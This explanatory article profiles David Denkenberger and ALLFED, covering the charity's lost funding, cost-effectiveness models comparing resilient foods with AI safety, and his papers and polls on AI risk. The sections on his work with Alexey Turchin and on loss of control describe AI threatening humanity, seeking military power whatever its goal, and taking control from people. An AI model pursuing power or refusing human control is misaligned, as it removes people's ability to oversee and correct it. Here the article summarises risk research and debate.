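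Denkenberger says the Survival and Flourishing Fund had provided most of ALLFED's funding for years. At the end of 2024, ALLFED learned that it would get far less than it expected, because the fund was turning towards AI safety.

The fund's method makes its decisions unusually informative. Each evaluator specifies how much good another dollar would do for each applicant, and how that changes as the applicant gets more. Tallinn specifies how far to defer to each evaluator, and software calculates the grants from these judgements. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $113,000 for ALLFED out of $19.01 million. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $30,000, almost three quarters less, out of a larger total of $34.33 million. That was less than the $40,000 ALLFED had already received as an advance.

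These allocations are the closest thing to an independent, quantitative evaluation of ALLFED, and they are unfavorable. The main panel of six evaluators allotted it nothing in either year. The tables don't include reasons, but a zero means only that the evaluators thought other applicants were a better use of the next dollar, not that they thought ALLFED's work was worthless. The turn to AI probably explains much of the result, but perhaps not all of it, since Global Shield, which lobbies governments about catastrophic risks of all kinds, received $424,000 in the 2024 round.

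Denkenberger replies that AI safety should get more money in total, but that the next dollar spent on resilience does a comparable amount of good. He made that case in April 2025 in an emergency appeal for $800,000 over the year. Without new money, he wrote, ALLFED would have to cut its budget in half and reduce its team in June.

At the end of 2024, ALLFED had enough assets to cover about 20 months of spending at that year's rate. But its income had fallen by 80% in a year and its main funder was leaving, so it was sensible to cut spending early to make its savings last. In June, it halved its team and programmes.

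One reader of the appeal gave about $6,000 and asked why Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders in effective altruism, wasn't paying for the work. ALLFED answered that several Open Philanthropy teams had discussed the appeal and decided it wasn't a fit. The teams gave no direct reason. Open Philanthropy had never given ALLFED a grant, though EA Forum's *Resilient food* page cites a 2020 grant from Open Philanthropy to Penn State University for research on emergency food.

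There is little other outside assessment of ALLFED. Charity Navigator lists the *ALLFED Institute* without a rating because it lacks the necessary data. Longview's grant shows confidence in the biofuel campaign, but not necessarily in ALLFED as a whole. ALLFED cites its own peer-reviewed estimates of cost per life saved, but people inside the organisation produced them.

In November 2025 ALLFED asked for money again, saying it needed about $400,000 beyond what it expected from major funders to keep its core team and most important projects going for a year. A small group of donors offered to match gifts up to $20,000. Among the stalled projects, ALLFED priced research on surviving a nuclear war that also wrecks infrastructure at $80,000, and another year of student work on the wood-powered car at about $30,000. A separate British charity, ALLFED UK (2025), reported that October that it was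 still waiting for funding to start any activities.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute another $14–28 million in its main 2026 round, with results due in the autumn, according to the grants directory Granted AI. The latest public figures for ALLFED's finances date from November 2025, and it is unclear whether the charity has replaced the money it lost.

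## What has he written and argued about AI?

Denkenberger's writing on AI is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. He first helped catalogue its dangers. Later he compared AI safety with his own cause, since the two compete for the same donors.

### The papers with Alexey Turchin

Denkenberger co-wrote *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) with Alexey Turchin of the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow. The paper describes several dozen AI catastrophes that could kill everyone or end civilisation. It leaves out lesser harms, such as accidents with self-driving cars. It grew out of a map of ways that AI could fail, which Turchin had drawn about three years earlier.

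They sort the catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by who or what causes the disaster. The AI's power roughly indicates how long people have to prepare. The cause shows what prevention should target: a careless programmer, a government building weapons, a company taking risks for profit, several rivals in a race, or the AI itself.

| Level of AI | What it can do | Example of a catastrophe |
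|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Does particular tasks well, such as driving | Someone gives a robot army the wrong command |
| Young AI | Slightly outperforms people and can improve itself | An AI threatens humanity with a doomsday weapon |
| Mature AI | Far outperforms people and controls the world | An AI told to maximise smiles covers the universe with printed ones |

A mature AI could also do great harm by breaking down, because everything it ran would stop with it.

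Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that no single safety measure would be enough. Many researchers try to align AI, which means giving it goals that match human values, but alignment wouldn't help if a terrorist used an obedient narrow AI as a weapon. Regulating one company wouldn't stop a race among many. Even two well-meaning AIs could fight over what is good for people. Banning AI would leave humanity without what Turchin and Denkenberger consider its best protection against engineered diseases.

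That argument works because each measure fails in at least one case. But a long list doesn't show how likely each item is, and they left the probabilities for later work. If one kind of catastrophe accounts for most of the danger, one measure could still provide most of the benefit.

Denkenberger and his co-authors estimated how close together the first AGIs might arrive. If about 100 teams all succeed within two years, evenly spaced, one will succeed roughly every seven days. Several AIs might then be improving themselves at once, with none far enough ahead to dominate. This conclusion depends heavily on the even spacing, because the leading team could just as easily be months ahead of the second.

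The paper is dated. It relies on a 2017 survey of researchers that gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. It also warns that narrow AI might one day write emails that pass for a friend's, which chatbots can now do. Today's chatbots are too general to count as narrow AI, but they don't fit the paper's description of "young AI" either. The paper is still cited, for example in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025).

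The two men wrote a related book chapter, *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*. A convergent goal is one that helps with almost any other goal, as money does for people. They argue that a young AI with rivals would seek military power whatever its final goal, so even a harmless goal wouldn't make it safe. They worry less about small killer drones, which they think are more likely to destabilise the world than to cause a global catastrophe by themselves.

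Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) also proposed a six-colour scale for communicating risks, modelled on the Torino scale that astronomers use for asteroids. Each colour corresponds to how much prevention a risk calls for. They thought the probability of extinction alone was hard to measure and didn't capture other aspects of a risk. They rated AI red, above nuclear war, a large global food shortfall, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, which were all orange. They rated supervolcanoes yellow and asteroids green.

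### Which cause gains more from the next dollar?

Denkenberger has rated AI as a bigger danger than the ones he works on. He defends his choice of cause by its marginal cost-effectiveness, or how much good the next dollar does, rather than its total importance.

Suppose AI safety is ten times as important as resilient foods, and donors have already spent $1 billion on AI safety and $10 million on resilient foods. Suppose returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of spending on a cause does the same amount of good. The value of the next million dollars is then the cause's importance divided by the millions already spent. That is 10/1,000, or 0.01, for AI safety and 1/10, or 0.1, for resilient foods, so the next million does ten times as much good if it goes to resilient foods. This advantage shrinks as resilient foods get more money and disappears when they reach $100 million, a tenth of the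 spending on AI safety.

In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) tried this with real estimates. Most of the inputs were very uncertain, so they used a Monte Carlo method. A computer picked a random value for each input from a plausible range, calculated the result and repeated the process 32,000 times. They took the share of runs in which resilient foods were more cost-effective as their confidence that foods are the better buy.

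They built two versions of the food model. For one, ALLFED surveyed 32 researchers who study global catastrophes, and eight replied. Co-author Anders Sandberg chose the inputs for the other. In the survey version, a nuclear war between the United States and Russia has an average chance of about 0.6% a year and would destroy 42% of humanity's long-term potential. Food preparations costing about $100 million would prevent 30% of that loss and stay useful for 20 years. Multiplying those averages gives a gain of about 1.5% of humanity's potential. Sandberg thought a war would destroy only 7%, but he expected the preparations to last much longer.

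The AI model came from earlier work by researchers in Oxford. With the inputs Denkenberger and his co-authors used, the expected loss from AGI is about 5% of humanity's potential. They assumed that about 500 people would be working on AI safety by the time dangerous systems arrived, and that doubling the total work would prevent 3% of the bad outcomes. They then compared foods with AI safety, assuming AI safety had already received $3 billion.

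| Spending on foods | Confidence that foods beat AI safety: survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 98% | 99% |
| Average over $100 million | 92% | 97% |
| The hundred-millionth dollar | 84% | 93% |

On average, the next dollar did 400 times as much good in the survey version and 100 times as much in Sandberg's version. By the hundred-millionth dollar, the advantage had fallen to six times or less.

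The survey version's result depends most on how much a 10% fall in world food production would damage the distant future. Survey respondents put the damage at 13% on average, while Sandberg put it at 0.03%, over 400 times less. The result of Sandberg's version depends most on the chance of nuclear war. AI safety became the better use of the next dollar only when the team set three inputs to pessimistic values in the survey version and five in Sandberg's.

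Denkenberger and his colleagues concluded that the result was robust, but they tested only the food inputs this way. Much of the gap comes from assuming that $100 million would prevent 30% of the damage from a nuclear war, while doubling all work on AI safety would prevent only 3% of the damage from AGI. Someone who thinks AI safety research is ten times more effective than they assumed would get a very different answer. The researchers say that the uncertainty outside the model is very large and greatly lowers their overall confidence.

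Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues had made a similar comparison for infrastructure loss in *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* (2021). They found a 50–88% chance that spending $40 million on preparations would be more cost-effective than spending on AI safety. They also wrote that AI safety was more important overall and should get more money in total.

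### Did the authors favour their own side?

Three of the food study's four authors had ties to ALLFED, which would gain if donors believed the result. Four of the eight survey respondents were also affiliated with ALLFED, and two of the eight were authors themselves. The authors disclosed all this and wrote that it probably biased the answers towards foods. In their defence, they used other people's AI model and raised its estimate of the risk, which favours AI safety in the comparison, though they also raised the cost of hiring a researcher, which has the opposite effect.

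Three specialists assessed the study for *The Unjournal*, which publishes expert evaluations of research, and gave it overall ratings of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist who disclosed that Sandberg was a friend, thought this kind of self-advocacy was common and hard to avoid, because people who know a subject well usually have a stake in it.

Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, gave the lowest rating. Bates objected to comparing foods with AI safety rather than with doing nothing, since a mediocre case for foods could look excellent if the case for AI safety was poor. Bates added that companies might develop some of the foods anyway. Bates found it absurd on its face that about $86 million could prevent some 40% of the harm from a nuclear war, and questioned whether the first dollar spent would achieve anything if a food is useless until the research is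 finished. Bates called it "premature" to move money from AI safety to foods based on this study alone.

Denkenberger and his co-authors replied that their cost estimate was probably too low and that they had since raised it. They defended their reasoning about the next dollar by saying that early research is cheap and makes later work more likely to succeed. They also said they wanted to attract new money to resilient foods, not take it from AI safety. That aim is reasonable, but a donor with a fixed budget still has to choose between the two.

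Anca Hanea, who specialises in modelling uncertainty, asked whether hidden factors might affect both halves of the model. The authors agreed that AI and nuclear war would influence each other in many ways, but said modelling this was beyond the paper's scope. Denkenberger's more recent case for resilience depends on that influence.

### Preparing for disasters that AI causes

In ALLFED's April 2025 appeal, Denkenberger wrote that resilience was competitive at the margin "even if timelines are short", meaning even if AGI is developed soon. He added that ALLFED needed less than 1% of what effective altruists were spending on AI safety.

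Short AGI timelines are a problem for Denkenberger's work because AGI would make food preparations obsolete, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better ways to survive a catastrophe. If AGI arrived in 10 years, preparations that would otherwise last for 20 would do about half as much good.

He replies that AI could make those years more dangerous. The *ALLFED emergency appeal* says AI could raise nuclear tensions and the risk of miscalculation, make it easier to engineer a pandemic, and enable cyberattacks that cut off electricity and stop industry. The Federation of American Scientists also says AI has "supercharged the threat of nuclear weapons". People would need food after any of these disasters, whether or not AI caused it. Some specialists in AI risk have also recommended spare capacity and rapid repair plans for critical infrastructure, which is close to what ALLFED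 studies.

This is his best argument for funding both causes, but it depends on how much AI would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and he doesn't give a number. In the ten-year example, AI would have to roughly double that chance to make up for the lost years. Resilience measures such as stored seeds and wood-burning stoves could keep people alive after a cyberattack or a war, but they wouldn't stop a hostile AI far more capable than people.

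Denkenberger also thinks that a catastrophe unrelated to AI could make AI worse. In the 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, he said the trauma could leave survivors with worse values, which might "end up in artificial intelligence that could define our future". If survivors became more suspicious and cruel and then built an AGI, it might preserve their values long after people would otherwise have recovered. Feeding people during the crisis could therefore affect the distant future even if civilisation never collapsed.

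It is hard to tell how much weight this deserves. Hunger and fear can make people less generous, but the Universal Declaration of Human Rights came after the Second World War. A catastrophe could also delay AGI, giving people more time to make it safe.

### Timelines, loss of control and pausing

Denkenberger ran a series of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2025 and summarised them in January 2026. The voters were few and self-selected, so the results are weak evidence of what effective altruists in general think.

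The poll on what the world should do about AGI got 39 votes. 13% favored never building it, 26% favored pausing AI now in some form, and 21% favored pausing if a particular event occurred or threshold was reached. Another 31% wanted some other regulation, and 5% wanted to speed up AI in a safe American laboratory. Voters were more relaxed about personal choices, with at least two thirds of 27 people finding it acceptable to work at an AI company in some role.

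For *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, Denkenberger asked when AI would be able to do the intellectual work of human experts, and when the world would get "crazy". The median answer to both was 2035. His examples of "crazy" included unemployment above 20% in most countries, widespread political unrest and economic growth above 10% a year. They also included AI disrupting the respondent's own plans, which is a much lower bar.

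He forecast that the world would get crazy about six years before AGI. He gave a 50% chance of at least one of his examples of this happening by 2029, which implies AGI in about 2035. He based this partly on modelling by the research group Epoch, which suggested that growth could reach 10% well before AI could do every job. One reader put the chance of AGI by 2035 at far less than one in 10,000, arguing that nobody can predict when scientists will solve a problem they don't yet understand.

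The polls on doom had even fewer respondents. Twenty-one people said what they would count as doom, and about 80% didn't include disempowerment, in which AI takes control but people survive. Twelve people estimated the chance that AGI would cause mass death, with a median of 15%. The median for disempowerment without mass death was also 15%, but only five to seven people answered, so one or two more votes could have changed it.

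Denkenberger thinks losing control to AI is much more likely than mass death. Some detailed comments under the poll match his summary and so are very probably his. They put the chance of mass death at 15% and the chance of disempowerment without it at 60%. He thinks an AGI would probably be kind enough to the species that created it to spare the Earth, since doing so would delay settling the universe by only about a month. But he finds it very hard to imagine a vastly more intelligent AI taking orders from biological humans forever. He counts even a peaceful takeover as doom if the AI stops people from settling space, because most of the future's potential value would be lost.

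In the same comments, he says developing AGI becomes unacceptable only when the chance of doom reaches 80%, compared with a median of 1% among the other voters. The difference is smaller than it looks, because most of the doom he expects is a peaceful loss of control, after which he thinks AGI might still end poverty, factory farming and ageing. He also wants to pause once AGI arrives, before anyone builds something much more intelligent. He fears that an earlier pause could become permanent and prevent conscious beings from ever settling the universe. If people paused at AGI, they might still be able to send out conscious AIs or computer copies of human brains.

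One reader called this way of thinking monstrous. The reader took doom to mean extinction, so that even a small chance of it meant millions of expected deaths, and said nobody has the right to take that gamble for everyone else. Denkenberger replied by asking about the billions of people who might die without AGI's help, and whether a United Nations vote would make the gamble acceptable. A vote would address the objection that a few people are deciding for everyone, but it wouldn't reduce the risk.

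His estimates also affect the 2022 comparison, because together they imply a 75% chance of doom, about 15 times the expected loss from AGI in that study. Spending on resilient foods has also grown, from under $1 million to perhaps $5 million, which under logarithmic returns makes the next dollar a fifth as valuable. With both changes, foods would be one to five times as cost-effective as AI safety, down from 100 to 400 times. This rough calculation treats disempowerment as a total loss, which overstates the case for AI safety, and ignores any increase in the risk of war or pandemics from AI, which would strengthen the case for foods. But the result fits his 2025 claim that resilience is "competitive" much better than the original ratios do.
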